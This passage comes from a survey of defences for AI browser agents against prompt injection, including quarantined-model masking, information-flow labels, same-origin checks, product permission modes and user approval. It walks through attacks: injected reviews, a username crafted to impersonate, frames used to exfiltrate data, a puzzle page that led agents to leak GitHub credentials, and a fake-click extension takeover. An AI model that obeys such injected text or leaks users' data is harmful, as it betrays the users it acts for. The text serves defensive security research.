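The second is more serious. The user wants to give "stefan01" developer access to a project, and the agent searches for "stefan". An attacker has registered a username that starts with "stefan" and continues with a claim to be the right person. If the claim leads the quarantined model to select that account, the attacker gains access to the user's code. The attacker has to guess the task and the search term in advance, and fit the injection into a permitted username. But the agent performs only the kind of action the user requested, so a defence against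 control-flow hijacking does not stop the attack.

On a marketplace, where sellers write the product names, a hostile listing could pass for the headphones the user named. The researchers suggest asking about all the candidates at once and treating more than one "yes" as a sign of tampering. This works when the genuine item is in the list and only one item should match. It doesn't help if the genuine item is sold out. It also doesn't help if the user wants any comfortable pair, because several honest listings may then deserve a "yes".

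*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents a newer system, COBRA, that restricts both the decisions an agent bases on such answers and the values it puts into its actions. It enforces these restrictions on outgoing network requests. Determining what a permitted request will mean to the user is still an open problem for COBRA and for most of these defences.

Skewing a set of reviews is harder than faking one answer. UCM sends each review to the quarantined model in a separate call, so an instruction to praise this product and condemn its rivals affects only the review that contains it. Suppose nine honest reviewers give comfort scores of 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8, for a median of 5. One hostile review with a score of 10 raises the median to 5.5. Raising it to 10 would take ten hostile reviews, which is about as much work as deceiving a human shopper.

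This protection disappears when a product has only one review, so the agent needs to know how many there are. It also depends on how the shop marks its page. If the owner puts a single placeholder over the whole review section, the quarantined model reads all the reviews together, and text in one review can change the model's answer about the others.

### Tests of masking

The researchers built ten websites, including a bank, a forum and a shop, and wrote ten tasks for each. Half the tasks required information from masked text. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4) completed about as many tasks with UCM as without it. The median cost rose by a factor of 1.05 to 1.84, depending on the model and whether the task needed masked text. About 15% of tasks cost less with UCM, apparently because the agent had less clutter to read and used the site's own filters instead of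 scrolling.

They also tried 41 types of task on a working copy of GitLab. Four of these required free text that UCM hides, such as the full name of a project's main contributor. For such tasks, the agent can report that it is stuck and get access to a quarantined model that is allowed to return text, but the user has to approve each answer first. With this option, the agents completed as many tasks as they did without masking. However, the user then has to notice injections that the design would otherwise keep out.

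For the security test, the researchers strengthened 12 WASP attacks on GitLab. They gave the hostile issues more believable titles, made the agent's reply depend on the issue's text, and had a second model rewrite failed attacks for up to five rounds. Against Claude Sonnet 4, 17% of the attacks succeeded without a defence, 8% succeeded when the prompt warned about injections, and none succeeded with UCM. Few attacks succeeded even without a defence, so the case for UCM rests mainly on its design.

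The researchers then left one element unmasked, the issue description that contained the injection, and 6% of the attacks succeeded. They note that this is still below the rates for the other two agents, perhaps because UCM's prompt had made the model more cautious. But the margins of error overlap, and the 6% measures how well Claude Sonnet 4 resisted these attacks. In the worst-case test, one missing mark lets the attacker choose all of the agent's later actions.

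### Finding untrusted text without reading it

Someone therefore has to mark every untrusted element. The researchers needed only 15 to 30 handwritten rules per site to do this for GitLab, Reddit and Booking.com, since one rule can cover every comment on a site. They also tested whether a model could write the rules when site owners don't.

Code first replaces all the text with its length and removes image names and user-written parts of links, to keep injections from misleading this model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the bare structure of the page and a short description of the site, and proposed rules over three rounds. The table compares its rules with the hand-written ones. The first three figures in each row are shares of the kinds of element that either set covered.

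| Website | Masked correctly | Masked needlessly | Missed | Share of untrusted kinds missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Booking.com | 78.4% | 15.8% | 5.8% | 7% |
| GitLab | 72.4% | 19.2% | 8.5% | 11% |

These results are good for a model that saw no text, but they are not a guarantee. Each kind of element, such as all review titles, counts once in the figures, so an attacker who finds one missed kind can use it on every page where it appears.

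*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) reverses the rules so that they name what the agent may see, and everything else stays masked apart from a few shortcuts. If a rule is missing, the agent loses useful information instead of reading an injection. The paper counts a region as user-generated if anyone except the site's operator can change what it displays. By this definition, even the time of a post is user-generated, since the author chooses when to post, but the word "created" in front of it isn't.

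### Labels that follow the data

UCM treats an answer as harmless once it has the right form, so a false "yes" gets through. Information-flow control instead records that the answer came from an untrusted source. It can also protect private data that the shop itself put on the page, such as the saved card.

Each piece of data has a label with two parts. The integrity part marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality part lists who may read it. When a program combines several pieces of data, the result is trusted only if all of them are, and only those who may read every piece may read the result.

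Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example without an attacker. Alex asks an assistant to answer some emails. One is from Priya and contains unpublished sales figures, and another is from Marco, who wants to see the figures but isn't allowed to yet. Only Alex and Priya may read the first email, and only Alex and Marco may read the second. After the assistant reads both, anything it writes is labelled as readable only by Alex, since {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't send Marco a reply without asking.

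The model's context, meaning everything it has read during the task, has a label too. Nobody can tell which part of the context influenced an output, so the harness gives every output the label of the whole context. When the model reads something with a stricter label, the context's label becomes stricter and stays that way. Once a shopping agent reads one review, the harness treats its outputs as untrusted for the rest of the task.

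*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea in FIDES, a system built at Microsoft for agents with named tools, such as one for sending email. If showing a tool's result to the model would make the context's label stricter, FIDES stores the result in a variable. Otherwise, it shows the model the result. The model can pass the variable to another tool, have a quarantined model process it, or reveal it and accept the stricter label. Before each tool call, code checks that no untrusted data influenced a consequential action and that private data goes only to permitted readers.

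On AgentDojo, the simulated assistant benchmark, 152 attacks succeeded against an undefended agent running on GPT-4o, and none against FIDES. But FIDES completed far fewer ordinary tasks, averaging 50% across the four settings compared with 84% for the undefended agent. An agent with the same checks but no variables completed 42%, because it soon read something untrusted and the checks then blocked it from acting. FIDES's lead over that agent grew from 8 to 16 percentage points with OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time.

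FIDES also lets a developer make an exception for untrusted answers that are only a yes or no, because they give an attacker just one bit of influence. One bit can still be enough to approve a payment. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that the evaluation of FIDES never used this exception. UCM builds it into its design.

Labels can also miss influence that passes through a decision. Dongol gives the example of a plan that sends the number 1 if a quarantined model answers "yes" to a question and 0 if it answers "no". The planner wrote both numbers, so neither is labelled untrusted, and a label check allows either to be sent. Yet whoever controlled the answer determined which number was sent. Costa and colleagues accept a similar gap for private data, which an observer may partly infer from the order of an agent's calls. They argue that closing it would rule out almost every public action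 after the agent had read anything secret.

### How SPIDES labels a shop page

SPIDES, by Zverev and colleagues, adapts FIDES to the browser, which has no named tools. The user keeps a list of trusted sites, and the owners of those sites label the elements on their pages. An element without a label takes the label of the nearest labelled element that encloses it. If no enclosing element has a label, it counts as trusted and public. Everything on an unlisted site counts as untrusted and public.

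SPIDES has two policies:

- **Trusted action:** neither the context nor the input to the action contains untrusted information.
- **Permitted flow:** the site that receives the data is among the permitted readers of the context and of any hidden values the agent sends.

Which policy applies depends on the browser tool and the site it acts on.

| Action | Condition |
|---|---|
| Reading the page, waiting, switching tabs | Always allowed |
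| Clicking, pressing a key, submitting a form or opening an address on a trusted site | Trusted action |
| The same actions on any other site | Trusted action or permitted flow |
| Typing or choosing an option without submitting, on any site | Trusted action or permitted flow |
| Running a script | Always blocked |

If an action doesn't meet its condition, SPIDES asks the user to approve it. The rules are stricter on trusted sites because SPIDES assumes that the user has accounts only there, so a click can spend money or change settings. On other sites, the main danger is a leak.

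Suppose the shop labels the product's name and price as trusted and public, a review as untrusted and public, and the saved card as trusted but readable only by the user and the shop. The context starts out trusted and public. SPIDES hides an element if it would make a trusted context untrusted, or if someone who may read the context may not read the element. The name and price therefore stay visible. SPIDES hides the review because it is untrusted, and the card because the context is public and the card is not.

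If the agent reveals the card, the context's readers become everyone ∩ {user, shop}, which is {user, shop}. If it then reveals the review, the context also becomes untrusted. The last two columns show what the agent can do at each point without asking the user.

| What the agent has read | Context's integrity | Context's readers | Click "buy" on the shop page | Type the text it has read into another site |
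|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and price | Trusted | Everyone | Yes | Yes |
| Name, price and card | Trusted | User and shop | Yes | Yes |
| Name, price and review | Untrusted | Everyone | No | Yes |
| Name, price, card and review | Untrusted | User and shop | No | No |

In the second row, SPIDES lets the agent type the card number into another site. It allows this because no stranger has influenced the decision, and the user may well have asked the agent to pay there. SPIDES therefore protects private data from attackers but not from the model's own mistakes.

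With SPIDES, a malicious reviewer can no longer make the agent buy anything unnoticed. But an agent asked for the most comfortable headphones needs to consider reviews. If it reads reviewers' opinions before choosing, SPIDES asks the user to approve the click on "buy". The reviewer may still have decided which product appears in that request, so SPIDES leaves the user to prevent manipulation of the outcome.

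SPIDES also assumes that a site does nothing important until someone clicks or submits. If a site saves a setting as soon as the agent selects an option, an agent that has read an injection but nothing private could change the setting without approval, because selecting an option requires only a permitted flow.

### The MicroNet test

Existing benchmarks lacked labels and had no harmless tasks that move data between sites, so Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet. Its 28 linked websites, which total 470 pages, include a shop, a social network and a search engine. Sixteen are on the user's trusted list. The benchmark has 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which require moving data between sites, and 56 attacks. Half of the attacks try to make the agent take a harmful action, and the other half try to leak data. The attacker may own a site, post on a legitimate one or control a frame such as an advert.

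The researchers tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic and ran each test five times. In 50 of the attacks, the attacker's text was an instruction. Whenever it reached a model that could act, the researchers replaced the model's output with the steps the attacker wanted, so the results depended little on the model's own resistance. The other six attacks planted false data that the task relied on. For these, the researchers used the models' real responses because they couldn't predict what the agent would ask.

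The table shows the range across the five models. SOPGuard is a defence that asks the user before data moves from one site to another.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5–95.7% | 58.2–91.1% | 0 |
| SOPGuard | 53.2–73.2% | 58.2–93.2% | 0.22 |
| UCM | 4.6–6.8% | 42.9–67.5% | 0 |
| SPIDES | 0% | 67.1–86.1% | 1.84 |

UCM stopped all the attacks that used instructions, as it was designed to. The only attacks that succeeded were ones that planted false data, and 43 to 63% of those worked. The overall success rate is low because MicroNet contains few attacks of this kind.

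UCM also completed far fewer tasks than it did in its developers' tests, where masking made little difference. Many of MicroNet's tasks involve passing on text, such as copying a hidden name from one site to another, which a yes-or-no answer, a number or a date can't convey. The researchers didn't include UCM's option of returning text with the user's approval, which would have helped. They also tested a variant, UCM+, whose quarantined model can write free text as long as the text stays hidden from the agent. UCM+ blocked every attack without asking for approval, but completed fewer tasks than SPIDES with every model. With Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, UCM+ completed 72% of tasks and SPIDES completed 82%.

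The difference comes from SPIDES's ability to reveal hidden text. Its agents did this about one to three times per task, which tightened the context's label and led to many of the approval requests. With Claude Opus 5.5, SPIDES outperformed even the undefended agent, because the model's safety classifiers often refused to process attachments that contained passwords, and masking hid those passwords from the main model.

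SPIDES's results assume a user who approves every request during an ordinary task and rejects every request that an attacker influenced. A user who clicked "approve" out of habit would let some attacks through. To compare the defences on equal terms, the researchers used a method from *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026). They made every defence ask for as many approvals as it needed to match SPIDES's guarantees, then counted the tasks each could finish within a given number of requests. With up to eight requests allowed, SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard or UCM on every model.

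Two of MicroNet's scenarios show that whether data crosses between sites is a poor measure of danger. In one task, the agent has to compare a discount on one site with the normal price on another, which requires it to enter the product's name on the second site. SOPGuard requested approval in all 25 runs, while SPIDES did so in four. In an attack on the social network, a private message instructs the agent to copy the user's recovery email address into their public profile. SOPGuard allowed the change because the data never left the site, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs. SPIDES let the agent type the address but blocked the click on "Save changes" because the message had made the context untrusted.

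That attack nearly succeeded, and it shows a weakness in SPIDES's labels. The labels list readers by whole site, so they can't distinguish a private page on the social network from a public one. If the profile had saved its text automatically, typing the address would have published it.

SPIDES roughly doubled the model cost per task, from $0.17–0.66 to $0.37–1.42. Most of the cost is for the text the models read, and the estimate does not include the discount providers give for repeated text.

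### Why would a site label its pages?

All of this depends on site owners labelling their pages honestly and correctly. Zverev and colleagues argue that labelling is similar to providing information for screen readers, which many sites already do. The UCM researchers add that the company behind an agent can ask for labels, as OpenAI has asked site owners to add accessibility tags for ChatGPT Atlas. Half of all internet traffic goes to 3,000 domains, mostly run by established organisations that have good reason to keep their own content safe.

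A missing label is easy to overlook because the page looks and works the same without it. In SPIDES, an unlabelled element on a trusted site counts as trusted and public, so forgetting to label a new comment box makes an attack possible. The site's owner also has to know where everything on the page comes from. Iqbal found that other companies' scripts often change a site's own elements, and SPIDES would treat any resulting text as trusted unless the owner had labelled it. A malicious script on a trusted page could also change the labels themselves, a threat SPIDES leaves to other defences.

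Microsoft's first products with these labels show the same tension between safety and convenience. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as an experimental part of the company's toolkit for building agents. The toolkit also treats a tool as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it, and Microsoft has asked developers whether the default should be stricter. Microsoft also worked with GitHub, the code-hosting service, to add labels to the connector that agents use to access it. These labels mark everything in a public project as untrusted and everything in a private one as trusted, which is simple to apply but ignores who wrote a particular comment. Microsoft plans to propose a common format for such labels, which so far describe the results of tools rather than the elements of a web page.

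Dishonest site owners are less of a problem for SPIDES than for UCM, which assumes that every site the agent visits is honest. A fake shop that isn't on the user's list can't label anything as trusted. To use its pages, the agent has to reveal their text, and from then on it can't enter the card details there without approval. This works only if the card details have a label. SPIDES treats the user's request as trusted and readable by every site, so a card number typed into the request could go to the fake shop without approval.

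## What limits do shipped browser agents have, and what does user approval add?

Most of the research designs need someone to label a site's pages or list its operations. Companies that sell browser agents want them to work on any site straight away, so they use coarser limits, such as a list of sites the agent may open. They also have models judge the agent's actions, and they ask the user to approve some of those actions. Only limits in code can pass the worst-case test, but the companies don't always say which rules they enforce in code.

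### What the companies enforce in code

Google's Gemini in Chrome has the most clearly described limit. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that Chrome keeps "origin sets" for each task. The agent can read pages from origins on a read-only list, and can read, click and type on pages from origins on a read-writable list. If an advert's frame comes from an origin on neither list, Chrome doesn't send its content to the model. The first version kept only the read-writable list.

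When the agent or a page tries to open a new origin, a separate model decides whether the task needs that origin. This model sees no page content, so malicious instructions in a review, for example, can't reach it directly. Code also checks any web address the agent's model writes and allows only known public ones, because an invented address could contain stolen data.

For the headphones task, the lists should keep a hijacked agent out of the user's mailbox. They wouldn't protect the account settings, which have the same origin as the headphones page, or hide text that another company's script writes into the shop's page. To prevent harm inside a permitted site, Chrome relies on its User Alignment Critic, a model that compares each proposed action with the user's request and can veto it. The critic receives only a description of the action, so it might well veto a change of email address,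 since the user asked for headphones, but might allow an order for the wrong headphones because it looks like part of the task.

Chrome also asks for the user's approval before the agent opens a sensitive site, such as a bank's, and before signing in with a saved password. Code triggers the request for sensitive sites by checking them against a list, and the model never receives the password. Before a purchase, payment or message, the agent "will try to pause", which depends on a model recognising that the agent is about to take one of these actions.

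Anthropic made its extension, Claude in Chrome, available to all paying users in August 2026. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In manual mode, the extension asks before each action. In automatic mode, the default in its newer side panel, a classifier checks each action and blocks any that seem unsafe. If the classifier keeps blocking actions, the extension goes back to asking about each one. In skip mode, nothing checks the actions automatically. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that detectors also scan the pages Claude reads, and that almost no test attacks got past the detectors and the classifier together.

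Anthropic prohibits some actions in every mode, including making purchases, creating accounts and permanently deleting files, but doesn't say whether code or the model enforces these bans. One prohibited action is "completing instructions from emails or web content". This is what a successful prompt injection makes an agent do, so enforcing the ban must depend on a model. Claude is also supposed to ask before entering sensitive information in every mode. Yet when dos Santos and colleagues ran the extension in the mode that skips approvals, it often submitted personal details to a hostile page. In the version they tested, this rule also seems to have depended on the model's judgement.

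OpenAI has retired its Atlas browser and moved the agent features into ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes an agent that runs on a remote computer with its own cookies and logins. It can't use the open tabs, saved passwords or existing logins in the user's own browser. When a site requires a login, the user types the password into a form that sends it to the remote browser without showing it to the model. The remote browser keeps the login for later tasks, so the separation weakens as the user signs in to more sites. ChatGPT is "designed to request confirmation" before payments and other consequential actions, and these requests again seem to depend on a model.

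OpenAI also offers extensions that give up this separation. In October 2026 it let ChatGPT click and type in the user's open Chrome tabs (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*). According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, Codex asks before it uses each new site, unless the user has turned these requests off. Chrome may give the extension permission to read and change data on every site, so only OpenAI's software enforces the limit.

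Perplexity has documented much less about its browser agent, Comet. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, found that Comet proceeds without approval steps once it has started a task, and found no documented containment apart from defences against prompt injection. Comet may have limits that Perplexity hasn't described, but outsiders can't assess them.

Where the companies don't specify, the table assumes that code enforces lists of sites and fixed approval steps.

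| Agent | Enforced by code | Left to a model's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | Which origins the agent can use; approval before sensitive sites and saved-password logins | Which origins the task needs; whether an action fits the request; when a purchase or message needs approval |
| Claude in Chrome | An employer's list of permitted sites; approval of each action in manual mode | Whether an action is safe in automatic mode; what counts as sensitive |
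| ChatGPT's cloud browser | Separation from the user's own browser; passwords hidden from the model; sites the user has blocked | Which actions need confirmation; whether a new site is safe, if the user has chosen automatic approval |
| Comet | Nothing documented | Whether a page contains an injection |

### One site's text, another site's data

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested whether seven agentic browsers keep content from different sites separate. They built test pages on two domains with facts about a fictional person, such as "Alice likes cats". They placed some of these pages in frames and others in separate tabs, then questioned each agent. If an answer drew on a frame or tab from the other domain, the agent had read across origins.

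The table leaves out Atlas without its agent mode. "Asks" means that the agent needed the user's permission.

| Agent | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Types on the page for the user | Typed when the page told it to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Asks | Yes | No |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | Asks | Yes | No |
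| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | Asks | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

An agent that can both read other sites' frames and type can carry data between sites. In the attack that Roesner and Kohlbrenner designed, a hostile page loads a second site in a frame. When the user asks for a summary of the page, an injected instruction tells the agent to include the frame's content and enter the summary into a form, which then submits itself to the attacker.

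This worked on Atlas in agent mode, as did the reverse, in which a hostile frame takes data from the page around it. The reverse is the more realistic danger, because an advertiser can place a frame in many pages, while sites with private data often block other sites from embedding them. Claude, Gemini and Comet had the same combination of powers, but the researchers had no injection that worked on them and weren't trying to develop a sophisticated one. Keeping sites separate in these agents therefore depends on the model's resistance to injection.

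Two agents, Atlas in agent mode and Claude, could read a password that the user had typed and the browser displayed as dots. Claude could also run its own scripts in any page or frame. Firefox was the most restrictive. Its agent received a page's text only when the user pressed a "Summarize page" button, and the text left out all frames.

An agent's memory can carry information between sites too. Towards the end of the tests, Comet correctly listed animals from pages it had visited earlier. A phishing site could use this to plant a false phone number for the user's bank, which the agent might repeat when the user asks for the number weeks later. This attack needs no instructions, so a detector that looks for them would miss it.

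The researchers gave the companies more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft responded in detail. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a full end-to-end injection attack. Anthropic and Firefox had not replied when the paper came out. The paper lists Perplexity as not having replied either, but the University of Washington's press release lists it as having declined the report. Roesner and Kohlbrenner urge users to be cautious with all these agents, especially Claude for Chrome, because it can run scripts.

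### Asking before data crosses between sites

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. SOPGuard, by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, is one way to do this. It works in four steps:

1. When the agent reads a page, code stores the text with a label for the page's origin.
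2. When the model produces something new, such as a summary, SOPGuard asks the model which stored texts it used. The new text gets all their labels.
3. When the agent is about to type into a page, code compares the text's labels with that page's origin.
4. If any label differs, a pop-up names the origins involved, and the user chooses "Approve" or "Deny".

The pop-up appears if any origin attached to the text differs from the page's origin. SOPGuard could avoid relying on the model by giving every new text the labels of all the pages in the agent's history, but then almost everything would trigger a pop-up once the agent had visited two sites.

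Wang and colleagues first measured the problem without SOPGuard. They built imitations of ten kinds of site that hold private data, such as banks and email services, and five kinds where an attacker might collect it, such as Reddit and Google Forms. Handwritten injections got Atlas to copy private data from the first group to the second in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to do so in 92. An open-source agent also leaked data without an attacker. When asked to summarise a page and enter the summary into a text box on the same page, it included content from another site's frame every time.

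Adding SOPGuard to this agent reduced the violations to zero and lengthened tasks by 2 to 6%. But Wang and colleagues don't count a transfer as a violation if the user approves it, so this result is evidence that the check worked on these attacks, but not that real users would press "Deny".

SOPGuard's second step is also weak because it relies on the model that read the injection to identify the sources of its own output. With harmless pages from up to ten origins, GPT-5.4 and o3 did this almost perfectly. But in the worst-case test, the attacker chooses the model's answer and can leave out the bank. Verbatim copies of a stored text are safer because code can match them without relying on the model.

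The detector WARD caught nearly all of the same attacks, but it also flagged 26 to 47% of harmless real pages, depending on the site, far more than in its developers' own test. Another detector, BrowseSafe, missed 41 to 64% of the attacks.

SOPGuard can't prevent harm within one site, because it compares only origins. If a malicious reviewer makes the agent post the user's card details in a public reply, the data both comes from and goes to the shop's page, so the labels match. Changing the account's email address or ordering the $2,000 headphones also moves no data between sites. This is why SOPGuard missed MicroNet's attack on the social-network profile.

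### Three attacks on products

A limit that stops one attack may do nothing against another, as three attacks that researchers demonstrated on shipped agents show.

Origin sets wouldn't have stopped Comet from buying the watch from a fake shop, because the user had sent the agent to shop there. SOPGuard probably wouldn't have either, since the user's saved card came from the browser rather than from another site's page. A ban on purchases enforced in code would have stopped the agent at the checkout. The user would then have had a chance to notice that the shop was fake, though the page might have fooled them too.

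In June 2026 the security company LayerX described an attack called BioShocking. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it worked on all six agents tested, including Atlas, Comet and Claude's extension. A hostile page presented a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, such as two plus two equals five. An agent that accepted this premise then treated the rules as part of a game. The page next told it to open another address and copy the contents of a text box. That address redirected to the user's private project on GitHub, where the agent copied login credentials and sent them to the attacker. LayerX used a harmless file in place of real credentials.

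A browser with no GitHub login, such as a new session of OpenAI's cloud browser, would have prevented this attack. SOPGuard would probably have shown a pop-up before the agent entered GitHub data into the attacker's page. Chrome's design checks new origins even when the page itself redirects, and it would probably have refused access to GitHub because a puzzle doesn't need it. Checking only the link wouldn't have worked, because the link pointed to the attacker's site. A ban on purchases wouldn't have helped either. According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem, Anthropic's fix failed and Perplexity closed the report without acting.

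In July 2026 Manifold Security showed that any other browser extension could take control of Claude for Chrome. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the extension starts one of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it didn't check whether the click was real. A few lines of code could fake a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. In the mode that skips approvals, this happened silently.

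The attacker chose the request in this attack, so it isn't a prompt injection, and most defences against injection would miss it. A critic that compares actions with the user's request would find that they matched, and an origin set based on that request would include Gmail. The direct remedy is to check that the click is real. Browsers make this possible by marking clicks generated by scripts. Asking for approval would also have helped, as long as the extension couldn't fake that click too.

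### What people can judge from a request

Approval works only if the user can tell a harmful request from a harmless one. Claude's newer side panel lets the user allow one action, deny it or allow everything on that site. Codex asks the user to approve the whole site. If the user has approved all of a shopping site and a review there contains an injected instruction to open the account settings, either agent may do so without asking again. Like SOPGuard, site-wide approval can therefore miss attacks that stay within one site.

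More detailed approval requests help only if the details are true. ChatGPT asks for confirmation in the chat, and if the agent's model writes the request, an attacker who controls the model can make it describe a $2,000 order as a $150 one. Code should instead build the request from the data the browser is about to send, and include the price, recipient or destination.

There is little research on user approval in browser agents, and the evidence that people become careless comes mostly from older studies. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite work from 2007 to 2010 which found that people don't reliably notice or act on warnings, and that frequent permission requests lead to fatigue and less secure behaviour.

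Carelessness is also understandable when attacks are rare. SPIDES's agents asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task. If one task in a thousand meets an attack that triggers a request, the user sees about 1,840 harmless requests for every hostile one. Approving everything would be right more than 99.9% of the time, so reading each request carefully would seem pointless long before the hostile one appeared.

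A page can also make a harmful step look routine. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LoginTrap*, cloned ordinary web pages and added a pop-up implying that the visitor had to log in to continue. The pop-up led to a fake login page with a description matched to the site. The attacker didn't know the user's task or which model the agent used. On average, 86% of attacks made the agent enter private information that the user had given it. The study didn't test people, but a request to approve a login would probably seem normal to a user too. OpenAI's separate password form keeps the password away from the agent, and a second model checks the login page for signs of phishing. If that model misses the fake page, the user may still type the password into it.

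Academic tests mostly avoid this problem. The SPIDES test assumed an ideal user, and Wang and colleagues treat an approved transfer as the user's own decision. If real users approved one in five hostile requests, a defence with a reported attack success rate of zero would let through up to 20% of the attacks that lead to an approval request.

One way to reduce approval fatigue is to ask users less often. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, a 2026 paper listed by the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab, studied what influences people's permission decisions and trained a model to predict them. Claude's automatic mode replaces most permission requests with a model's judgement. However, the remaining protection is then a classifier, which an attacker can try to fool.

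### Letting the agent draft and the user submit

The user can let the agent prepare everything and then submit the result personally, instead of approving each step. OpenAI promotes this approach in one of its example prompts, reprinted by Rijo, which asks ChatGPT to fill in an event registration form "and stop before submitting". The Chrome Web Store's *Codex* page describes an agent that fills in forms and then stops for confirmation. Chrome's agent can hand over to the user at the payment page, and Claude's ban on purchases should have the same effect.

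For the headphones task, approving each step might mean a dozen requests to allow a click or some typing, and the user would learn little about the outcome from most of them. If the agent drafts the order instead, the user makes one decision at the checkout, where the shop's own page shows the product, price and delivery address. A hostile review can't change that page on an honest site, so the user would see the $2,000 price. Pressing the shop's button also takes slightly more thought than dismissing a pop-up, although no study seems to have tested whether people check drafts more carefully.

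A prompt that tells the agent to stop before submitting is only an instruction, and the agent may not follow it. To pass the worst-case test, code has to block every way of submitting until the user acts. This includes controls that save a setting immediately, because they leave the user no draft to review.

Checking a draft doesn't protect data that page scripts copy during typing or that the agent enters in hidden fields. So even when the user submits the form, it still helps if the user approves private data before the agent enters it. The agent also needs to submit some things itself along the way, such as a search or the first page of a long form.

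A draft also shows only what the agent chose. The user can see that the headphones cost $150 but not that a hostile review made the agent reject a better pair at the same price. The agent could list the alternatives it considered, but a hijacked agent could leave some out.

Checking the draft also works only if the site displays accurate information. A fake shop can show $150 at the checkout and charge $2,000.
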